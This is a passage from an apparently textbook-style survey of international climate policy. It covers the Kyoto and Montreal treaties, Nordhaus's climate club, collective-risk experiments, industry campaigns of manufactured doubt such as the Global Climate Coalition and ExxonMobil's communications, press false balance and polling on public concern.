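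In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), Almer and Winkler compared each major emitter with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries and US states without Kyoto limits whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. If Kyoto had worked, a country's emissions should have fallen below those of its synthetic control. Almer and Winkler found very little evidence of this.

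Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, reached a more favourable result with a more general form of the same method. She estimated that emissions in the ratifying industrialised countries were about 7% lower than they would have been without the protocol.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Aichele and Felbermayr found roughly the same fall in domestic emissions as Maamoun, but reached a harsher verdict because they counted imports. Almer and Winkler looked for an effect in one country at a time. A country's emissions vary with the weather, the economy and the opening of a single large power station, so a 7% cut may not stand out. An average cut of 7% across a group of countries is easier to detect, so Almer and Winkler's null results are weak evidence against an average effect.

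Both estimates of 7% may also overstate Kyoto's effect. The kind of government that joins an international court may be more likely to adopt climate policies with or without Kyoto, in which case Aichele and Felbermayr gave the treaty too much credit. Maamoun's figure could include the effect of anything else that reduced emissions in the ratifying countries at about the same time. Winkler argues in *No, it wasn't successful* that there will never be a definitive answer but that any reductions were minimal. The countries with limits produced roughly a quarter of world emissions by 2010, so even a 7% cut with no leakage would have lowered the world total by less than 2%.

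### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual counterexample. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every country eventually joined, and CFC production has almost ended. Countries could have free-ridden on this treaty too, by staying out and benefiting from the restored ozone layer while still using cheap CFCs.

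The negotiators dealt with this by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying CFCs from those countries and, later, stop selling CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing certain products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out of the ozone treaty but loses 1 for every member that stops trading with it. Staying out is worthwhile if the treaty has three members, but not if it has eight. This is an assurance game, in which each country prefers to cooperate if it is confident that enough others will. Barrett calls it a coordination game and credits the trade restrictions with turning the ozone problem into one. The treaty also reduced the risk of joining early, because it took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled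 chemicals, had ratified it.

Countries also had much more to gain from acting on ozone than on climate. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost.

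With numbers like these, a large country would phase out nearly all its CFCs without a treaty, so full cooperation would require little more of it. This is close to the exception Barrett describes, in which a large coalition can hold together because its members would have made most of the cuts anyway. The trade rules probably mattered most for poorer countries, which used few CFCs and had more urgent problems. Richer members also set up a fund in 1990 to pay those countries' costs. It is hard to know how well the trade penalties would have worked on their own, because the national benefits of cutting CFCs were also unusually favourable.

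### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or a permit market. To make staying out expensive, members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making the goods caused emissions.

He tested the idea on a model with 15 countries and regions. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other high-income countries have joined and the United States is deciding whether to do so. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

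| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Net result without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Net result with a 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend an extra $11.6 billion to avoid an extra $3.4 billion of damage to itself, so it does better by staying out. With the tariff, it gains $44.1 billion by joining.

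No region joined in any simulation without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in, because many countries preferred paying the tariff to making such deep cuts. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Nordhaus estimated that a price of $50, charged everywhere, would cut emissions by 36%, so the club could overcome much of the free-riding and still fall far short of net zero.

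The result also depends heavily on how much the tariff benefits the countries that charge it. In the example, most of the American gain from joining is the $36.7 billion that the United States makes by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Nordhaus assumed that these outsiders would not retaliate. If they did, the gain could shrink or disappear. He wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but they would have to negotiate and enforce that agreement too. Barrett had warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to work on climate might lack credibility and legitimacy.

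No government has set up such a club. The closest existing policy is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which has applied a charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity since January 2026. Importers pay for the emissions from making these goods at about the price that European producers pay for permits, less any carbon price already paid abroad. The EU is phasing in the full charge by 2034.

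If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of CO2 and permits cost €70 per tonne of CO2, the importer would owe the EU €140 under the full charge. If the exporting country had its own carbon price of €30, its government would collect €60 and the EU €80. Other countries therefore have a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the money. In 2025, Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law to set up a permit market.

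Nordhaus had expected carbon charges on imports to do little to increase participation. They tax only the carbon in traded goods, and most emissions come from goods and energy that countries produce for their own use. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a foreign carbon charge gives it almost no reason to close a coal-fired power station. The EU designed its charge mainly to stop factories from moving abroad.

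### Games with a dangerous threshold

So far, each extra tonne of emissions has done about the same harm. But the climate may have thresholds beyond which the damage suddenly becomes much worse, such as the point at which a large ice sheet begins to collapse irreversibly. A known threshold could make countries cooperate without tariffs, because a country that failed to do its part would bring the catastrophe on itself.

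Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, turned this into a game with real money. Groups of six students played ten rounds without talking to one another, and each student started with €40. In each round, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each faced a 90% chance of losing that money. Players would each keep €20 if they all paid €2 a round, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. Five of the ten groups reached the target.

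Barrett thought the others failed mainly because the players could not communicate. If they could make a treaty, he argued, all six would agree to pay €20 each. If one left, the other five could commit to paying €84 between them, leaving €36. The sixth player could pay the €36 and keep €4, or refuse and face the 90% chance of losing €40, which would also leave €4 on average. Either is worse than staying in the treaty and keeping €20.

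Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a game with communication in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding.

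Ten groups played under these rules. For another ten, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. For a third set, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and for the last set both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel chose the uncertain values after the players had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group contribution (chips) |
|---|---|---|
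| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Location of the threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The players' incentives explain much of the difference. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have contributed 135, the last player can pay €6 for the remaining 15 and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and each also receives €0.05 for every chip contributed, which makes a chip worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to all ten players together. Once the cheaper chips are gone, a chip costs €1, so uncertainty about the threshold brings back the prisoner's dilemma, in which contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

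When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only its location was uncertain, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, and pledged about 158 per group. But 82% then contributed less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg saw a similar pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, where governments named a limit of 2°C but pledged too little to meet it.

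Some uncertainty about the threshold may do no harm. With the stakes of this game, an extra €1 chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, instead of the game's 100. In further experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow enough (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014). Climate scientists' estimates are far less precise. A study that Barrett and Dannenberg cite places the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of CO2 in the air.

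Even when players knew the threshold, two of the ten groups failed, each because one player contributed far less than they had pledged. The players were students with equal resources and equal potential losses, playing for small sums, whereas governments negotiate for decades on behalf of countries whose resources and potential losses differ. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the incentives than about how often governments would succeed.

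### Is free-riding the main cause of delay?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that scholars have relied on free-riding to explain climate politics far more than the evidence justifies. They find that the strongest claims about it fail in many important cases, based on data, archives and interviews with policymakers. If fear of free-riders drove policy, they reason, governments would match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty restrained free-riding. Yet the European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, a year after the United States had rejected it.

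They think conflict within countries explains climate policy better than free-riding does. Climate policy hurts some groups, such as coal companies and their workers, and benefits others, such as makers of wind turbines. A government's policy depends on which side has more influence. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. Manufacturers and senators from energy-producing states opposed it for reasons that had little to do with China's emissions, and Congress passed a small increase in the petrol tax instead.

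Aklin and Mildenberger also argue that much of the evidence for free-riding would look the same if domestic conflict were the real cause. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, for example, senators demanded limits on developing countries' emissions, as they would if they feared free-riding. But a senator who wanted to protect a coal-mining state would also have had reason to make that demand, knowing that developing countries would refuse. Industry groups were lobbying against the treaty at the time.

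Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that a theory of free-riding does not require governments to match one another or to do nothing without a treaty. Barrett's simple model supports both points, since a country acting alone abates a positive amount, b/c, whatever the others do. If the United States leaves, the best choice for a European government outside any coalition does not change. So the European and Japanese ratifications do not refute the theory.

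But this defence also makes the theory harder to test. If it is consistent with both action and inaction, a test has to show whether countries do more than their own interest would justify, and that depends on disputed estimates of the damage. The European Union produces about 17% of world output. If each tonne emitted does $25 of damage worldwide, Nordhaus's formula gives the EU a self-interested carbon price of about $4. At the $190 that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023, the price is about $32. European permits have mostly cost more than €60 since late 2021, well above either figure, but they cover less than half of the EU's emissions. The average price across all EU emissions may be close to what self-interest would justify on the higher estimate.

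Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, criticises the standard view on different grounds, arguing that action by some countries can make it easier for others to act later. Germany's subsidies, for example, helped make solar panels cheap. In Barrett's model, the cost of cutting emissions is fixed, so a country that moves first does not lower it for others. If early action reduces costs enough, more governments may later cut emissions for their own benefit, without needing a treaty.

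Free-riding seems the better explanation for why the world as a whole did too little and why no strong treaty held. It explains much less well why Britain passed a lasting climate law while Australia repealed its carbon price, since both countries could free-ride. Explaining that difference requires looking at who stood to lose in each country and how much power they had.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If the main obstacle is free-riding, governments need penalties for countries that stay out, but if it is domestic opposition, compensating coal regions or building up clean industries may achieve more. The Montreal Protocol fits both explanations, because it had trade penalties and also the support of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which expected to sell the substitutes.

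## Organised doubt about climate science

Coal, oil and electricity companies stood to lose a great deal from limits on emissions. From 1989, many of them paid to persuade politicians and voters that the science was too uncertain to act on. Researchers call this manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty about a scientific finding that is spread deliberately by people who would lose from action on it. But climate scientists also had real doubts, especially in the early years, so it matters what they knew when governments made each decision.

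### What scientists knew at Rio, Kyoto and Paris

In each of its six assessments, the IPCC judged whether people had caused the warming observed so far.

| Year | The IPCC's conclusion | Next major climate conference |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could still be natural, and a clear answer is unlikely for a decade or more | Rio, 1992 |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate" | Kyoto, 1997 |
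| 2001 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years is likely (at least 66% probable) to be due to greenhouse gases | – |
| 2007 | The same is very likely (at least 90%) | Copenhagen, 2009 |
| 2013 | It is extremely likely (at least 95%) that people are the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century | Paris, 2015 |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Glasgow, 2021 |

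The IPCC was certain in 1990 that adding greenhouse gases to the air would warm the Earth, but it did not yet know whether this warming was large enough to distinguish from natural swings in temperature. To find out, scientists looked for patterns that natural causes would not produce. A brighter sun, for example, would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it.

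At Rio, a delegate could honestly say that nobody had shown that people were changing the climate. At Kyoto, a delegate could still say that the size of the human contribution was unknown. By Paris, neither claim was tenable. Scientists still disagreed about how much warming to expect, which left room to argue about how far to cut emissions but gave little reason to doubt that cuts were needed.

### The Global Climate Coalition

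The Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, ran the best-documented campaign against emission limits. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructed its history from tax filings, congressional testimony, press reports, company archives and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers founded it in June 1989, a year after Hansen's Senate testimony. The Montreal Protocol had recently forced chemical companies to accept mandatory cuts, and the founders wanted to prevent similar limits on carbon.

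The coalition grew from 16 organisations to a peak of 79 in 1991. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the members on average, and oil and gas companies only 15%, although the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, represented all the major oil companies. The manufacturers' association helped fund the coalition until 1994, after which all its income came from members' dues. The coalition's recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million, a small sum for a group trying to influence a world treaty.

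By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would harm the economy, and developing countries had to act too. It used them against one decision after another:

| Target | What the coalition did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, 1992 | Presented two sceptical scientists to the press the day before an IPCC report; handed out a video claiming that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry | No binding limits |
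| President Clinton's climate plan, 1993 | Hired the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison; gave evidence to Congress four times | Voluntary measures only |
| Berlin conference, 1995 | Sent 25 delegates; circulated a report denying any increase in severe weather | Governments opened talks on binding limits |
| IPCC's second assessment, 1995–96 | Joined public attacks on one of its lead authors | Governments endorsed the assessment |
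| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Met members of Congress weekly; helped to launch a $13 million advertising campaign | The United States signed but never ratified |

The coalition did better in Washington than abroad. In Berlin it faced over a hundred governments, most of which wanted binding limits. In the Senate it needed only 34 of the 100 votes to block a treaty, and many senators came from states that produced coal or oil.

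The coalition's attack on the science failed fairly quickly. Ben Santer was the lead author of the IPCC chapter that found a discernible human influence on the climate. Critics, including the coalition, accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, publicly explained the changes and defended him, and an IPCC official later told Brulle that the attack had been "totally ineffective". The oil company BP left the coalition in October 1996.

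The coalition's own advisers also wrote, in a 1995 primer on climate science, that the sceptics did not offer "convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming caused by greenhouse gases. The coalition dropped that passage from the version it distributed and went on telling politicians that the science was unsettled. This is better evidence of manufactured doubt than the public claims alone, because some people who made such claims may have believed them.

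In its campaign against Kyoto, the coalition relied more on its other two arguments. The 1997 advertisements used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work" and warned of higher petrol prices. The coalition's demand for cuts by developing countries is not enough to establish its motive, as with the senators who voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Brulle, however, thinks the coalition made the demand at Rio to rule out binding limits.

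### Written plans for spreading doubt

Two leaked documents give clearer evidence of motives. In April 1998 the New York Times published details of a plan that the American Petroleum Institute had drafted with staff from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several conservative groups. The drafters wanted to stop the United States from ratifying Kyoto. They wrote, "Victory will be achieved when average citizens 'understand' (recognize) uncertainties in climate science".

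The group proposed to recruit five scientists who had not yet taken part in the debate and train them to speak to the press. It would also supply material to science teachers and set up a centre to brief journalists and members of Congress. The budget was at least $5 million. It is unclear how much of this the group carried out after the leak, so the plan is better evidence of what it intended than of what it achieved.

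Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave similar advice to his party in a 2002 memo on environmental language. He warned that voters would change their views if they believed scientists had settled the question. "You need to continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", he wrote. He also admitted in the memo that the scientific debate was closing against his side. In 2019 he told a group of Democratic senators that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using the memo.

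### Economists hired to stress the costs

A company that loses the argument about the science can still argue that action costs too much. The coalition commissioned its first cost study within weeks of its founding. According to that study, cutting emissions by 20% by 2000 would raise electricity prices by 20% for industry and 15% for households. In 1998 the coalition circulated an estimate that Kyoto would cost a family of four $2,700. Another study it sponsored put the economic losses at up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion.

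In *Weaponizing Economics* (2022), the historian Benjamin Franta traced several of these studies to a small group of consultants. The oil industry hired some of the same economists for decades, from the 1993 fight over Clinton's energy tax onward. They typically counted the cost of cutting emissions but left out the damage that the cuts would prevent. By that method, a policy that costs $100 and prevents $150 of damage appears as a $100 loss. Paul Bernstein, who worked on several of the coalition's studies, acknowledged to Franta that they had deliberately not told the whole story.

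Cost estimates are harder to discredit than false claims about temperature because they depend on guesses about future technology, and respectable economists disagreed widely about them. Industry funding also does not make an argument wrong. Richard Richels, who co-wrote the 1996 case for making most emissions cuts later, worked for a research institute funded by electricity companies, but his argument about replacing old plants at the end of their lives has to be judged on its merits. The consultants' studies were misleading mainly because politicians cited the costs as if they were the whole calculation. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, for example, he quoted a figure of 2.7 million lost jobs from a study by the consulting firm NERA. Business groups had paid for the study, which did not estimate the benefits of cutting emissions.

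### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

Exxon began serious research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. In a 1980 communications plan, its staff wrote that the company did this research because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". The researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted the plan in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the company's projections of future temperature with the warming that followed. It covers 16 projections from 12 internal memos and published papers dated 1977 to 2003, and counts a projection as accurate if its trend matched the observed one within the margin of error.

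Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were accurate. Of the other six, two predicted too much warming and four too little. Some graphs showed several scenarios, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. On average, the projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists within the margin of error. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same. The company's projections averaged 67%, while those Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

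These results show that Exxon's scientists were good at their jobs, but not that the company had secret knowledge. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and four of the 16 projections came from outside researchers. According to Scientific American, the company replied that its scientists were only keeping pace with the field and had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. Its spokesman Todd Spitler said "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023). But publishing in scientific journals does not answer the charge that the company told ordinary readers something different.

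Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tested that charge on 187 documents. They compared the company's internal papers and scientific publications with its advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) in the New York Times. They classified each document by whether it acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, expressed doubt about this, did both, or took no position. To be fair to the company, they did not count doubts about whether warming was happening in documents from before 1991, or doubts about human causes in documents from before 1996.

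Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubts. Without that allowance, only 17% acknowledged the problem without also doubting it, and 61% did both. In 1982, for example, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, but that doubling carbon dioxide could raise the temperature by 1.3 to 3.1°C. That was a reasonable summary of the science at the time.

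Nine of the advertorials that expressed doubt about climate science appeared in 1997, the year the Kyoto Protocol was adopted. In one, Mobil, which had not yet merged with Exxon, told readers that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

ExxonMobil replied through a vice president, Vijay Swarup, that the study sampled less than 3% of the available advertorials and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which merged only in 1999. The company also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, to review the study. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* quotes her conclusion that "the coding scheme shows bias".

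The complaint about the sample turned out to matter little. For a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched 1,448 advertisements, most of them about other subjects, and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on climate change. Of these, 72% expressed doubt, a somewhat smaller share than in the original sample.

The complaint about the merger is stronger. The internal papers came mainly from Exxon and the advertorials of the 1990s from Mobil, so the comparison is partly between one company's private views and another's public ones. But in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes cited an internal Mobil report from 1983 that said doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C. The merged company also kept questioning the science. In 2005 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, was asked on television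 whether people were causing the warming and said that "the science is not there to make that determination". In 2001 the IPCC had judged that they probably were, in a report that an ExxonMobil scientist helped write. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, but the company did tell the public less than its scientists knew.

In 2019, ExxonMobil won a New York lawsuit over its statements on climate change, according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. The case concerned what the company had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, so the judge did not decide whether it had misled the public about the science.

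### Balance in the press

Journalists also helped spread doubt, usually without meaning to. They are trained to quote both sides of a dispute, but when nearly all experts are on one side, giving both sides equal space misleads readers about where the evidence lies. Media researchers call this false balance.

*Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution. Only 6% presented the human contribution alone, and another 6% mainly expressed doubt about it.

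Some of this balance was reasonable, since the IPCC was undecided until 1995. But in 1988 and 1989 most articles stressed the human role, and equal treatment became the norm only from 1990, even as the evidence grew stronger. In a later study, Maxwell Boykoff found that false balance had largely disappeared from American newspapers by 2006 and had never been common in the British papers he examined. The journalistic convention of quoting both sides cannot fully explain the American pattern, because British reporters follow it too.

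Industry groups tried to get their views into the papers through E. Bruce Harrison's public relations firm, which briefed reporters, placed opinion articles and paid outside experts to speak for the coalition. In promotional material that Brulle quotes, the firm claimed to have "turned the tide on press coverage". But public relations firms have good reason to exaggerate their success to future clients, and nobody has shown how much of the false balance this one caused.

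### How much delay did organised opposition cause?

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode made one of the few numerical estimates of lobbying's effect. They studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped most American emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

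Meng and Rode first estimated how much each listed company would gain or lose from the bill by comparing its share price with the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on whether Congress would pass such a law. If a company's shares fell when the odds rose, investors expected it to lose. They then combined these estimates with records of lobbying spending. Companies on both sides lobbied, but those that expected to lose did so more effectively. Lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued this drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion.

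Lobbying therefore mattered in this case, but the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing even without it. The estimate covers every kind of lobbying, including arguments about costs and requests for free permits, so it does not show how much of the effect came from doubt about the science. One bill is also weak evidence about 30 years of policy.

The evidence on Kyoto is similarly mixed. Brulle cites talking points for a 2001 White House meeting with the coalition, which include the line that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". That may have been flattery, and the Senate was already firmly against the treaty. After the unanimous Byrd–Hagel vote, the coalition tried to raise money for another advertising campaign, but most member companies thought the treaty was already dead. The coalition had helped bring about that vote, though the senators' objections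 were about costs and developing countries, not the science.

Countries with little organised denial also delayed. Japan had no equivalent of the Global Climate Coalition, but its main business federation resisted mandatory limits, and its emissions in 2007 were about 9% above its Kyoto baseline. China and India put economic growth first and needed no campaign to persuade them. Still, doubt in the United States could slow other countries too. American negotiators had kept binding targets out of the 1992 convention, and when the United States stayed out, other governments had a reason to offer less.

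Party loyalty may also explain some of what people attribute to organised doubt. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that politicians appeared in American news coverage of climate change far more often than organised sceptics did. Many voters may simply have adopted their party's position. But the two explanations overlap, since politicians may have got their arguments from people who were promoting doubt. Luntz, for example, wrote his memo for Republican politicians.

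Organised opposition probably delayed US climate policy by years, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the whole world was slow to act. Casting doubt on the science was only one of its tactics, and by 1997 it was no longer the most effective one.

### From denying the science to arguing for delay

Few large companies now deny that people are warming the climate. Supran and Oreskes found that 15 of ExxonMobil's advertorials from 2005 onward accepted the problem, but 14 did so only implicitly, usually by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. The word "risk" appeared in 13 of them. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) argue that the company also stressed consumers' demand for energy. That shifts attention from the companies that sell fuel to the people who burn it.

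People who fully accept climate science can still argue for delaying action, and William Lamb and colleagues sorted such arguments into four groups in *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020). Some people say that others should act first, some trust in future technology or voluntary measures, some stress the harm that climate policy would do, and some claim that it is too late to prevent disaster.

Most of these arguments contain some truth, which makes them harder to answer than denial. Climate policy can hurt poor households, and a government that raises this may want to protect them or may want an excuse. Lamb and colleagues list the claim that other countries would free-ride among these arguments, though many economists regard free-riding as the central problem. A useful test is whether the speaker proposes a remedy, such as payments to poor households or a tariff on countries that stay out.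 These arguments are also older than they seem, since the Global Climate Coalition was already using arguments about cost and fairness in 1990.

The US government returned to disputing the science in 2025. In July the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers known for their scepticism. They accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet but argued that the damage would be smaller than most scientists think, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal, and the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger. By December the Environmental Protection Agency had removed human causes such as burning fossil fuels from its web page on why the climate is changing, according to Down To Earth.

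When the agency proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, it cited the five researchers' report to weaken the scientific case. The finding had determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which gave the agency its legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. By the time it completed the repeal in February 2026, it relied mainly on a legal argument that did not depend on the science. It argued that Congress had never given it the power to regulate these gases from vehicles to address global climate change. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

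Countries also argued over science at the UN talks in Bonn in June 2026. *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) reports that the European Union, Switzerland and several developing countries held a press briefing to denounce "coordinated attacks" on science by fossil-fuel interests. Fiji's chief negotiator, Sivendra Michael, said some countries were trying to remove references to the IPCC and the 1.5°C limit. Another negotiator said Saudi Arabia and India were among them.

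Kate Dooley, a researcher at the University of Melbourne who followed the talks, thought the accusation of climate denial was wrong. Large developing countries argue that the scenarios the IPCC assesses place too much of the burden on them, and that rich countries should cut faster because they emitted more in the past. A government can hold that view and still accept everything the IPCC says about the causes of warming. It is harder to defend leaving the 1.5°C limit out of a description of the Paris Agreement, as one negotiator said Saudi Arabia had begun to do.

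Countries also disagree about when the IPCC should publish its next assessment. The European Union and small island states want it in time for the Paris Agreement's review of progress, which ends in 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Kenya and Russia oppose speeding it up, arguing that developing countries need more time to assess the work. The IPCC's member governments have failed to agree on a timetable at five meetings in a row, so they may have to conduct the review without the newest science.

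## Public attention to climate change and its effect on governments

The companies that spread doubt wanted to reach voters as well as politicians, since a government that fears losing votes over inaction may act even if industry objects. But voters can be worried about climate change without putting much pressure on anyone. Pollsters measure concern by asking people how worried they are. They measure salience, which is how high people rank the issue against others, by asking them to name the country's biggest problems, without suggesting any, or to say what will decide their votes. Concern about climate change has been widespread for decades, but the issue's salience has usually been low.

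### Worried people with other priorities

Americans worry more about global warming than they did in 2002, but they are no more likely to name the environment as the country's most important problem. Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming. In March 2002, 29% answered "a great deal". In March 2026, 44% did, and another 22% answered "a fair amount", according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Gallup also asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, and they can give more than one answer. In March 2002, 2% named the environment. Gallup (2026) reports that 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change in July, compared with 28% who named the government or poor leadership and 12% who named immigration.

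Asking people to name the most important problem facing the country today can understate their concern about climate change. The worst damage is still to come, and someone who ranks climate change fourth may never mention it. The research company Ipsos records every issue that people in Britain name as important, but in January only 7% named pollution, the environment or climate change, and 2% put it first (Ipsos, 2026). Many more people agree that the issue is important when it is mentioned to them. When Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), offered people a list of issues in April, 54% chose climate change and the environment.

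Widespread concern about climate change or the environment does not always make it a leading issue for voters. King's College London's *Climate change and political priorities* reports a British survey from December 2023 in which 46% called climate change the most important problem facing the country or one of the most important, but it came joint 11th among the issues respondents expected to decide their vote. Before the 2000 presidential election, Gallup found that 67% of Americans would choose protecting the environment over economic growth, but environmental protection ranked eighth out of 12 issues in importance for their vote.

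Climate Advocacy Lab (2026) reproduces Gallup's worry figures, and Ipsos (2021) and Circular's *Environmental anxiety hits highest level since 1990* give earlier readings of the British series. These are some of the high and low points:

| Period | Americans who worry a great deal about global warming | Britons who name the environment unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | 35% (May 1989 and April 1991) | 35% (July 1989) |
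| 1997 | 24% (October) | – |
| 2000 | 40% (April) | – |
| 2007 | 41% (March) | – |
| 2011–2012 | 25% (March 2011) | 2% (September 2012) |
| 2019–2021 | 46% (2020) | 21% (October 2019), 40% (November 2021) |
| 2026 | 44% (March) | 7% (January), 13% (August) |

The British question covers every kind of pollution, so the figure for 1989 includes people who were thinking of acid rain or the ozone layer. Gallup dropped the words "greenhouse effect" from its question in 2009, but this probably made little difference. That year it asked half the sample each version, and 35% said they worried a great deal under the old wording, compared with 33% under the new.

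### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs offered a general explanation for such swings in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that public interest in many social problems goes through five stages, whether the problem itself is getting better or worse. In the first, only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event alerts the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last, the problem receives little attention apart from occasional revivals, although the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the period of enthusiasm usually survive.

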